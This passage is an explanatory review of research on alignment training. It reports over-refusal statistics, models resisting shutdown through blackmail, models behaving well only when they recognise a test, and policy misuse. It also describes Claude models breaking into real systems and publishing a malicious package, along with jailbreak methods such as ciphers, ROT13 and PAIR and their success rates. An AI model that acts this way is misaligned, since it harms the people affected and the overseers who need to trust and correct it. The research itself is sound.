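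In the best method for deception, for example, the agent planted a claim about a fact such as a country's capital in a passage and asked the model to continue truthfully. The training answer corrected the claim if it was false and carried on if it was true. The prompts were otherwise the same, so a model that always contradicted the planted claim would fail to match the training answers when the claim was true. The method used between 2,000 and 2,600 examples, all with answers based on what the model itself said when it was under no pressure.

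The training method mattered as well as the data. In a follow-up on sycophancy, agents restricted to supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6% of the gap, even when they could choose any permitted data. Agents that could also train the model to match the output probabilities of a reference copy of itself closed 18.7%, compared with 26.4% for agents with no restrictions. The follow-up covered one failure in one small model, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how well these restricted versions generalised.

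### How both results can hold

A control experiment by Chen and colleagues explains much of the disagreement between the studies. When a team of agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third, where the result was minus 12%. Chen and colleagues then repeated the test on jailbreaks, with three teams each optimising for a different benchmark. All three teams made progress on their own benchmark, but the winning methods changed the average score on the others by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

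Tuning to one narrow test therefore failed to generalize in this study too. The successful methods had to improve results on several tests with different wording and formats, so many surface patterns can't explain their success. The agents also used the benchmarks to choose among methods and wrote the training data separately, whereas Kutasov and colleagues imitated the failing scenario in the training data. A few agents did try to copy a benchmark's format into the training data, but none of the ten attempts the researchers found ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted.

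The studies also measured different kinds of generalization. The Petri audits of the small models tested for the same failure in new scenarios, while Anthropic's assessment covered misaligned behaviour in general. Training that eliminated deception in every scenario would do well on the first kind of test but might barely change the results of the second.

Even within one failure, a benchmark can exaggerate the improvement. For deception, the agents closed about 85% of the benchmark gap on average across several runs. But in audits with Petri, which scores the worst moment of a conversation from 1 (safest) to 10, the reported method lowered the average score from 7.5 to 5.7, a little over a quarter of the way to 1. For prompt injection, the reported method lowered the average from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the way. For both failures, most of the audit gain came from reaching the middle of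 the agents' rankings, and for deception the top-ranked method did no better under audit than a mid-ranked one. Only four methods were audited per failure, so it is uncertain where returns diminish, but the last few points gained on a benchmark may not be real progress.

Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, try to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 by changing only the training data. The checkpoint had received some supervised alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual procedure. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 found about 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. Anthropic calls the smaller dataset roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. But Sonnet 5 had optimised the Petri score directly, so the audit was no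 longer an independent test, and the production procedure has to produce good behaviour in many situations that the audit doesn't cover.

Optimising for an audit score can also reward refusal. In a similar week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the top submission scored 48 out of 100, but the researchers rejected it because it had become more likely to refuse harmless requests. The best submission without this problem scored 22.

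### Models that recognise a test

Good scores could also come from evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave well only for that reason. Training on synthetic honeypots could make this worse, because thousands of scenarios written by a language model are likely to share signs of staging, such as an incriminating email that turns up at just the right moment. A model that learned the rule "behave well when the situation looks staged" would do well both on those scenarios and on the honeypot tests.

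Training on chats about users' dilemmas gives a model less practice at spotting staged scenarios, so evaluation awareness is a less plausible explanation for its effect. It is still possible, because the tests were staged and a model could have learned to recognise tests elsewhere in its training. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have read about it, but they could still have noticed that it looked artificial.

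Reading the model's reasoning helps only partly. In one published transcript, the model trained on advice considered five responses to its planned shutdown. It rejected blackmail as manipulative and a violation of privacy, and accepted the company's decision. It did not suggest that the scenario was staged, but models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

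Researchers can also steer a model by changing its internal activations as it runs. Lindsey's team at Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against evaluation awareness, to make it less likely to treat a scenario as a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses this work as its motivating example. If misbehaviour rises under steering, some of the original good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test, although the steering may also have had other effects.

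In their runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues had a judge rate evaluation awareness in the audit conversations, and they rejected any method that increased it. This is a useful precaution, but the judge can detect only awareness that shows in the text.

### When models mistook real systems for a test

In 2026, models' belief that they were in a simulation was linked to worse behaviour. Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

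In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public library of Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had relied on such statements to treat the first three cases as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed the task to continue, and that the models had acted recklessly.

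Anthropic tested this by altering the evidence at points in the transcripts and rerunning the models from there. Clearer signs that the situation was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that it had permission. In the reruns, it continued to act against the company 69% of the time. A domain record showing a long-established business left the rate at 67%, a banner forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero.

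Mythos 5 needed to learn to act carefully when the evidence went against its preferred conclusion, while Opus 4.7 needed to learn to check for permission. A developer who built training data by copying the incidents might miss this difference. The same demonstrations of a model stopping could teach either lesson, or only that models should stop in hacking exercises.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated. The company then built one and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test doesn't show how often they would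 do the same on real systems. The rates are also probably inflated, because the auditing model tried to elicit harmful actions.

Models have also failed in other new scenarios. In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers. In December, Lindsey, who heads a team that investigates such failures, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement rather than a measured rate. It is compatible with the success of the advice data, since nearly the same chats had little effect without their final rewrite.

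Anthropic has some evidence that more varied training would have helped Mythos 5. It took a checkpoint from the middle of the model's reinforcement learning and continued training with additional alignment environments. In one type, a legitimate obstacle made an ordinary task impossible, and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. On 12 held-out scenarios, a judge scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 for the checkpoint, 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with the extra environments. Some of those scenarios also pressured the model to finish a task by breaking a rule, so the test was fairly close to the training data.

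Anthropic had trained an earlier version of Mythos 5 with a few such environments. It chose a version trained without them, partly because employees found that version more usable and partly because it suspected the environments made the model lazy. Alignment tests at the time showed only a small decline, within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic now thinks removing the environments was a mistake.

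## What the model's answer in the training data should contain

Training on Anthropic's chats about users' dilemmas had little effect until Claude rewrote the answers to the same dilemmas. So after choosing the requests, a developer still has to decide how the model should answer them. The table shows four answers that could go into the training data for the request "How can I get into my neighbour's email account?"

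| Type of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." |
| Refusal with its reason | "I can't help with that. Reading your neighbour's email without her permission is illegal and invades her privacy." |
| Reasoning trace, then an answer | Trace: "The account belongs to someone else, and nothing suggests that she agreed. Instructions would help the user spy on her, so I should decline." Answer: "I can't help you get into her account." |
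| Safe partial answer | "I can't help you get into her account. If she is locked out and wants your help, she can start with the provider's recovery page." |

The fixed refusal is the easiest answer to write, but later training can easily overwrite it. It is the same whatever the user asks, so it fits the keyword shortcut as well as a general disposition. The other three answers contain information about the request, which might push the model towards the intended rule.

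### Refusal phrases and reasons

Kim and Kim started with answers that had a refusal phrase followed by at least two sentences of explanation. They used a language model to cut each answer to the phrase alone or the explanation alone, changing the remaining wording as little as possible. They then fine-tuned four base models on each version. The table shows the share of harmless XSTest questions that the models answered after training on 256 or 2,048 safety examples.

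| Model | Refusal only, 256 | Refusal only, 2,048 | Refusal and reason, 256 | Refusal and reason, 2,048 | Reason only, 256 | Reason only, 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 16% | 39% | 35% | 71% | 70% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 41% | 49% | 43% | 75% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 40% | 44% | 42% | 68% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31% | 20% | 37% | 34% | 65% | 54% |

With 256 examples, adding a reason to the refusal made over-refusal worse in three of the four models. With 2,048 examples, adding a reason reduced over-refusal in all four, mainly because training on that many refusals without reasons had increased it so much. Dropping the refusal phrase reduced over-refusal far more than adding a reason did.

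Training on reasons alone made the models only slightly less safe. With 256 examples, they complied with 3% to 6% of requests in MaliciousInstruct, a set of plain harmful requests, compared with 0% to 3% for the other versions. When GPT-5.1 rather than Llama 3.3 70B judged the answers, the rates for these models were 0% to 2%, so even this small difference is uncertain.

The refusal phrase seems to do harm partly because it is always the same and always comes first. Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation, and the share of harmless questions answered fell from 71% to 44% for Llama and from 65% to 54% for Qwen. The phrase isn't a refusal, but it marks the start of a warning. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, a model trained with the phrase thanked the user and recommended a plumber, while the model trained on reasons alone explained how to use epoxy putty. Moving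 the refusal phrase to the end of the answer raised the share of harmless questions Llama answered from 39% to 60%. Using 15 different phrasings also helped Llama and Mistral but made little difference to Gemma and Qwen.

Kim and Kim also compared general reasons for refusing, such as "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal", with specific ones, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal". Models trained on specific reasons answered 72% to 83% of the harmless questions, 12 to 14 percentage points more than those trained on general reasons. They also complied with more of the harmful requests, by up to five points. Specific reasons probably vary more in their opening words, so part of the gain may have the same cause as the gain from dropping a fixed phrase.

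These results mostly concern harmless questions. On four benchmarks with more difficult harmful requests, including jailbreaks, average compliance was lower after training on reasons alone than after training on bare refusals for Llama (20% against 25%), Mistral (15% against 27%) and Gemma (13% against 16%). For Qwen, it was 15% after both. Adding the refusal phrase to the reasons changed these averages by only one percentage point. Training on reasons therefore gave some protection against less familiar attacks, but not much in most of the models.

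### Deliberative alignment

A reason in the answer comes after the model has started to respond. A reasoning model can work through a request first, and developers can train that process directly. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method for doing this, which the company used on its o-series reasoning models. It has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
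2. Put the relevant part of the safety specification in the system prompt and have the model answer safety-related requests. Its reasoning traces then refer to the rules. A judge model that can see the rules filters the results.
3. Remove the specification from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the traces and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that can see the rules.

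In earlier methods, developers used written rules to produce or label the training answers, but the model never saw the rules. OpenAI argues that a model trained this way has to work out the intended standard from examples, which takes more data and leaves the boundary imprecise.

One published trace shows how the method could help with an unfamiliar disguise. A user sent o1 a request in ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and told it not to print the decoded text. In its trace, o1 decoded the message and found a question about payments that the police could not follow. It classified the encoding as a trick, went through the policy on wrongdoing and refused. GPT-4 had often complied with requests encoded in Base64, and reasoning might prevent this kind of failure.

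OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless XSTest questions. It also reports strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios, but gives no figures for this in the announcement. The comparison with other models can't isolate the effect of the training method, because o1 also differed in its general training and spent more computation on each answer. The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, adds that the test jailbreaks were designed against models that did not reason about policies. Attacks aimed at the reasoning might work better.

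thezvi also objects that the method teaches a model which rules to follow, and that this helps only if the model already tries to follow them as their authors intended. Covert misbehaviour, the target of a 2025 test of deliberative alignment by Schoen and colleagues, bears directly on that objection. There the model has to apply the rules to its own conduct, with no suspicious request to alert it. Success on such a test is also harder to interpret, because training a model to reason about rules against deception could make it better at recognising tests of deception.

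### Reasoning with guidelines

Wang, Qin and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. They used the same harmful requests as in their refusal training, and GPT-4o again wrote the answers, but this time with guidelines in its prompt. It had to reason in steps, reflect on its progress and give its reasoning a safety score from 0 to 1. Before answering, it had to check the lowest score and refuse if that score was too low. Two other models discarded examples that broke the guidelines or did not refuse. The researchers then removed the guidelines from the prompts and trained on the remaining examples.

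The table gives the attack success rate with one fixed answer per prompt, after training on 5,000 harmful and 30,000 harmless instructions.

| Test | 8B, plain refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, plain refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreak templates | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Cipher | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
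| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |
| PAIR | 96% | 68% | 94% | 58% |

Training on reasoning reduced the success of every attack, but much less for persuasion and PAIR, which hide the purpose of a request behind a plausible story. The gains were also smaller when training started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which its developer had already safety-trained. For that model, the success rate fell from 21% to 6% for past-tense attacks and only from 32% to 26% for persuasion.

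A further test, on an 8B model and the smaller dataset, added the parts of the guidelines in stages. Training on step-by-step reasoning alone cut the success rate of the cipher attack to 2.5%, compared with 50% after training on plain refusals. It barely helped against jailbreak templates, which succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 31.5% after plain refusals. Adding reflection and scores reduced the template rate to 11%, and adding the final check reduced it to 4.5%. In one example from the version without the final check, the model rated its own draft extremely harmful, with a safety score of 0.0, and then produced it anyway. The training answers therefore had to show the model acting on its assessment of harm as well as making it.

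The final check included an instruction to refuse "without hesitation", which may have made the model more cautious in general. Wang, Qin and colleagues found that the model did not get worse on average at coding, mathematics and tool use, but these tests contain few requests that look harmful. Without tests on harmless questions written in jailbreak form, the low attack success rates do not show how much better the model became at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

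One result suggests that the reasoning models had learned more than a habit of refusing. Successful PAIR attacks usually relied on invented roles or scenarios, so the researchers put a new guideline about this before the test prompts. The attack success rate fell from 68% to 14% for the 8B reasoning model and from 58% to 4% for the 70B one. The same guideline left the 8B refusal-trained model at 96% and reduced the 70B one only to 84%. The reasoning models could apply an instruction absent from their training data, although the researchers had written it after seeing the attacks.

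### The same examples without the reasoning

If reasoning teaches a model why to refuse, removing it from the training data should make the model less safe. Wang, Tu and colleagues tested this with the 1,000 STAR-1 examples, which follow the pattern of deliberative alignment. DeepSeek-R1 generated their reasoning traces. The researchers trained three reasoning models and three ordinary chat models on the full examples and on the final answers alone. The table shows average safety on four benchmarks.

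| Model | Before | With reasoning | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.1% |
| Reasoning, Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
| Reasoning, Llama 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 1.5B | 81.6% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Chat, Qwen 7B | 80.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Chat, Llama 8B | 85.0% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

The reasoning models needed the reasoning traces, especially the smallest model, but the chat models did better without them. On jailbreaks, the Llama chat model gave safe answers 87.2% of the time after training with traces and 99.6% after training on answers alone. Wang, Tu and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar style of the traces disrupted what the chat models had already learned about safety.

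That explanation is plausible because the three reasoning models had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so its traces matched how they already worked. For these models, removing the traces also changed the format, which could explain some of the loss. The table measures only safety, and a model can reach 99.6% by refusing nearly everything. Still, the chat results are evidence against any general claim that more reasoning in the training data makes a model safer. Developers should at least put the training answers in the format the finished model will use.

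Reasoning in the training data does not guarantee that a model will recognise harm it has to infer. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested the 7B Qwen reasoning model after training on STAR-1. When a long text stated the harmful goal directly, the model responded safely every time. It was less reliable when it had to put the goal together from separate fragments, even though a reasoning trace is meant to help a model combine information.

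### Safe partial answers

All the methods so far train the model to decide whether to refuse. But many requests have both harmless and harmful uses, and the danger often depends on how much detail the answer contains. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two prompts that asked for the same electrical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge. OpenAI's o3, trained on refusals, answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one. GPT-5 declined to give the details even for the engineering version, but pointed to safety standards and offered a circuit template without numbers.

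OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method called safe-completions, which builds on deliberative alignment. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a partial answer that stays within the safety rules, and a refusal that explains itself briefly and offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, two reward models score each response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and safety, and the total reward is the product:

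$$r = h \times s$$

Suppose a user asks which methods car thieves use. To use invented scores, detailed instructions might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A broad overview of well-known methods might get 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The helpfulness score also counts useful alternatives, so when the model cannot safely answer at all, offering one can earn more than a bare refusal.

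Yuan and colleagues trained two matching models, one with refusals and the other with safe-completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with unclear intent, slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity, and about as safe on the rest. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which scores a hard refusal as 1 and general safety advice as 2.

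Human reviewers give better evidence, because they did not see OpenAI's policy. On 2,000 prompts related to illegal activity, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The share they rated as clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. They found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons, and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

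The differences between GPT-5 and o3 were larger. Among unsafe answers to questions about biological risks, for example, 14.7% of GPT-5's could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But these two models differ in much besides their safety training. The matched pair differed in both the demonstrations and the reward, so the experiment supports the method as a whole but does not show how much the partial answers in the training data contributed. The prompts also came from ordinary use, so good results on them do not establish resistance to new jailbreaks.

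### The same action with and without ethical reasoning

In both versions of the honeypot data that Kutasov and colleagues used, the AI turned down the unethical option. Training on answers that showed only this decision reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, while training on answers that also included reasoning about the ethics reduced it to about 3%.

The researchers got the second kind of answer by adding an instruction to the system prompt while Claude wrote its responses, then removing it before training. In the most effective version, they told Claude to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception and object openly to unjust rules while leaving final decisions to humans. They turned off Claude's hidden reasoning, so "reasoning" here means the explanation in the visible response.

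Two sample answers show the difference. In one, written without the instruction, the AI described its task, its goals and the possibility of sabotage, like a situation report. In the other, the AI could alter performance data that made it look worse than a competitor. It wrote that changing the data would be falsification, called the metric unfair, and planned to document the problem and raise it through proper channels.

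The two AIs' actions were the same only in that neither gave in to the temptation. The instruction also encouraged openness and deference to human decisions, and the second AI did things that the first did not. The model may have learned from those additional actions as well as from the reasons. A developer can use the result without knowing which of them mattered, but the result does not prove that explanations alone caused the improvement.

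Omitting the final rewrite of the answers in the advice data raised misbehaviour from 1% to 19%. Omitting the step that improved the prompts raised it only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error, so nearly all of the effect came from the answers. But a rewrite can change the advice, the tone and the amount of detail as well as the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues did not test these separately, so it is unclear which of them reduced misbehaviour.

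### Whether the reasons cause the improvement

Answers with reasons are usually longer, and the length itself could help by giving the model more text to learn from or more room to compute. Kim and Kim tested this by keeping only the first sentence of each reason, making the answers about as short as a bare refusal. The four models still answered 69% to 74% of the harmless XSTest questions, so length does not explain the reduction in over-refusal. They did not repeat this test on jailbreaks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which simple reasoning gave comparable safety, which also suggests that long traces are not essential.

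Answer length is harder to rule out as a cause in the experiment by Wang, Qin and colleagues. With the smaller dataset, their reasoning format raised the 8B model's score on school mathematics problems from 8% to 67%. Working in steps evidently helped the model whatever the subject, and the extra computation may also have helped it decode ciphers. In Anthropic's experiment, the honeypot datasets with and without ethical reasoning each contained about 30 million tokens, and a repeat with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each gave similar results. A difference in the amount of data is therefore an unlikely cause, but the token totals include the long scenarios, so they do not show how long the answers were.

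A second possibility is that the model copies the judgement of a stronger one. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that larger teacher models gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, so the choice of teacher affects the quality of the data. In both STAR-1 and the experiment with guidelines, a stronger model wrote the bare answers as well as the reasoning, but the student saw much more of the stronger model's thinking in the versions with reasoning. Anthropic's results largely rule out this explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote the answers and learned from them. OpenAI's original method also trains a model on its own traces.

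Filtering could also matter. Wang, Qin and colleagues filtered the examples with reasoning but apparently not the plain refusals, so better selection may explain part of their gain. In STAR-1, examples with top grades worked much better than lower-graded ones, even though both contained reasoning. But STAR-1's version without reasoning used the same selected examples, so filtering cannot explain why the reasoning models got worse without the traces. Anthropic filtered both sets of honeypot answers for good behaviour. When the researchers instead selected answers using the preference model from Claude's ordinary training, the results were worse than with the 15% dataset, so stricter selection by that score worked less well than improving the answers.

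Kim and Kim's comparison of specific and general reasons comes closest to ruling out all three explanations, since the requests, the source of the answers and most of the wording were the same. But it measured over-refusal and compliance with plain harmful requests, where the model doesn't have to generalise far. Anthropic's experiments show a much larger effect in situations further from ordinary chat, though with weaker controls. A direct test would swap the reasons between scenarios in the reasoned honeypot answers and leave each AI's actions in place. The length, style and filtering would hardly change, but the reasons would no longer fit the actions. If training on the swapped answers reduced misbehaviour just as much, the model could not have been learning from the reasons.

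## Rules, cases or explained values in the written guidance

The reasons in training answers usually come from a written document. Claude rewrote Anthropic's advice data with part of the constitution in view, and OpenAI's reasoning models wrote their first safety traces with a specification in the prompt. A developer has to decide whether such a document should list detailed rules, describe how to handle particular cases, or explain the values behind the conduct it asks for.

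A model tidying a company's files might be able to finish sooner by deleting records that a court has requested. A rule could forbid deleting anything under a legal hold. A case could describe an assistant that found a court's letter in a folder and left the folder alone. An explanation could be that people need to be able to check what an assistant has done, and deleting evidence makes this impossible. The same model might also be able to save time by switching off an audit log. The rule doesn't mention logs, and the case is similar only in some ways. The explanation applies to the log, but the model has to infer that switching it off would also stop people from checking what it has done.

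### One principle or many

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) was an early Anthropic test of how specific a constitution has to be. The researchers trained preference models, which score a chatbot's answers, to give lower scores to answers that showed any of five traits: a desire for power, a desire for self-preservation, a desire to copy itself, a taste for risk, and insistence on an identity of its own. They generated questions about the traits and a pair of answers to each question, and a language model picked the better answer according to a written principle. In one version, the principles addressed each trait by name. In the other, the principle was to pick the answer that was better for humanity, worded in nine different ways. Both versions used the same questions and answers, so any difference in the results came from the principles.

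The 175-billion-parameter preference model trained on the general principles came close to the trait-specific one on several traits. It did worst on identity, where it preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity. But training on the general principles worked better than training on the specific ones for picking out the less harmful answer in ordinary conversations, which neither set of questions had targeted. Crowdworkers also judged an assistant trained with the general principles to be almost as harmless as one trained with a constitution aimed at harmful answers.

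Only the largest model identified the five traits well using the general principles, so the result depended on what that model had already learned about human welfare. Most of the test items also measured whether the chatbot would say a given sentence, such as one about shaping politics to serve its goals. A model can reject that sentence and still misuse a company's email account.

Kundu and colleagues' more basic worry was that a very short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) develops the point from a legal perspective. A model will interpret a phrase like "good for humanity" using its training data, which represents some perspectives better than others, and developers may find it hard to see the resulting bias before release. More specific principles gave Kundu and colleagues finer control.

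### The case for each kind of guidance

OpenAI is the developer most closely associated with rules, although its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a document with both background values and "explicit, legible rules". A rule settles a question in advance. Graders can check whether an answer follows it, and outsiders can read it and object to it. The best argument for adding more rules, given in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), is that they cover more situations, while values may be too vague to constrain a model in one nobody foresaw.

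Jin and colleagues favour cases. Their example is an instructor who hosts a simple website for students to attack. A model with a rule against writing cyberattacks would refuse to help. A better answer would consider whether the target is a controlled teaching environment and how easily someone could reuse the code against real systems, but such judgements are hard to put into a rule. Jin and colleagues compare rules to statutes and cases to precedents, which show how a court applied a statute to particular facts.

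Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on explained values. The argument for this is that a model that knows why a rule exists can work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't cover, and should be able to tell when following it literally would defeat its purpose. The danger is that the model can also use its reasoning about values to excuse bad conduct.

### Model spec midtraining

Li and colleagues developed a method that can teach any of these documents, which makes it possible to compare them. They call it model spec midtraining, and it is a form of document training. It has five steps:

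1. Write a model spec that describes the intended behaviour and, usually, the reasons for it.
2. Have a language model write a large and varied set of documents that discuss the spec, such as memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies.
3. Train the base model on these documents in the same way as in pretraining.
4. Fine-tune it on ordinary instructions, so that it becomes a chat assistant.
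5. Fine-tune it on demonstrations of the behaviour in the spec.

The documents are meant to determine which lesson the model takes from the demonstrations. The cream cheese experiment mentioned earlier first tested this. Li and colleagues wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same tastes, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One spec appealed to affordability and the other to American culture. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats about cheese. The affordability copy then preferred cheaper and more accessible things in art, transport and fashion. The American copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

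Copies trained on the documents without the cheese chats showed these values less strongly, so the chats strengthened the values even though they never mentioned one. The wording of the documents also mattered. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, a press account of the study, the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and mentioning both in the same text was not enough.

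Cheese preferences don't conflict with a model's self-preservation, so Li and colleagues also ran a test where good conduct could. A model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced, and it can try to prevent this by leaking confidential information or endangering an employee. The researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation that explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why an agent with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. The spec also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single chat exchanges without tools.

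For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned other copies on demonstrations that included reasoning about the spec, as in the supervised stage of deliberative alignment. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour.

| Model | Before | Demonstrations with reasoning | Documents, then demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the demonstrations achieved this alone. On both models, training on documents and then on demonstrations without reasoning also beat training on demonstrations with reasoning. This could help developers who read a model's reasoning traces to look for misbehaviour, because training directly on the traces may make them a less accurate record of the model's reasoning.

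The comparison left out the reinforcement learning stage, so it does not test deliberative alignment as OpenAI uses it. The advantage also depends heavily on the model, at 43 percentage points for Qwen2.5 and 7 for Qwen3. The demonstrations were far from the test in format, but the spec addressed the same temptation that the test presented. The result therefore shows that a model can apply a lesson about self-preservation from documents and chat to its actions. It does not show how much the same documents would help with other problems, such as fraud on a user's behalf.

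A reader raised another concern in the discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* on the forum LessWrong. A model that already has a concept of itself when it is trained on the spec might learn only that its developers want it to display certain traits, and act as if it had them. One of the researchers replied that the method normally starts from a base model, which has no concept yet of the assistant it will become. But for the email agent they had started from models tuned as assistants, to see whether the method would work on finished products. The large reductions therefore came from the order of training that the reader considered riskier.

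### How many demonstrations the documents replace

Li and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same rate of misbehaviour as without them. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations had no reasoning and about 10 times fewer when they included it.

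These ratios don't count the documents, so they measure the reduction in demonstrations rather than in total training. Needing fewer demonstrations still saves a developer money when good ones are expensive to write or check.

The advantage can disappear with enough demonstrations. When Qwen3 trained on large numbers of demonstrations with reasoning, it came close to zero misbehaviour with or without the documents. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method might add little for a developer that already trains heavily on reasoning. But a test on which both versions score almost perfectly can't show whether one would do better in a harder situation. Each of these results also comes from a single training run, whereas the main results average four.

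### Adding reasons or adding subrules

To compare kinds of guidance, Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules. The second added the reasons and values behind each rule. The third divided each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. The researchers used the same amount of training data for each spec, included reasoning in the demonstrations, and again tested the models as email agents.

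Adding either subrules or reasons to the rules reduced misbehaviour. The two differed most clearly in their effect on what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful act. The Decoder gives an example in which a model treated its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action that a rule was supposed to prevent. With bare rules, the policy misuse rate was 20% for Qwen2.5 and 6% for Qwen3. Subrules lowered it to 12% and 2%, and reasons lowered it to 2% and 0%.

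This is good evidence that explaining a rule makes it harder to misapply, at least for Qwen2.5. In Qwen3, the results for the two additions differed by only two points. The measure also depends on what the models wrote in their reasoning, and a model could misapply a rule without writing down how.

All three specs contained the five rules, so the experiment compared two ways of extending rules and did not test values on their own. The Decoder reports that concrete guidance worked better than general principles such as "behave like an ethical human". This fits the worry about very short constitutions and suggests that the successful explanations worked partly because each was attached to a specific instruction.

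### Documents and stories about Claude's constitution

Anthropic has used document training on its production models since Claude Opus 4.5. Claude first listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divided them into several thousand subtypes. It wrote several documents for each subtype, and a fresh copy of Claude then reviewed and rewrote them. Claude was told to vary the tone and include some documents critical of the constitution, but any conduct the documents attributed to Claude had to comply with it. The most effective documents imitated ordinary internet text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student's report might discuss a country's constitution.

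Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on fiction about AIs that behave well, hoping to counteract the influence of science fiction in the pretraining data. Stories can include a character's reasons as well as its actions. Some of these stories showed an AI handling criticism calmly or setting boundaries in a hard conversation, but none was written to address blackmail.

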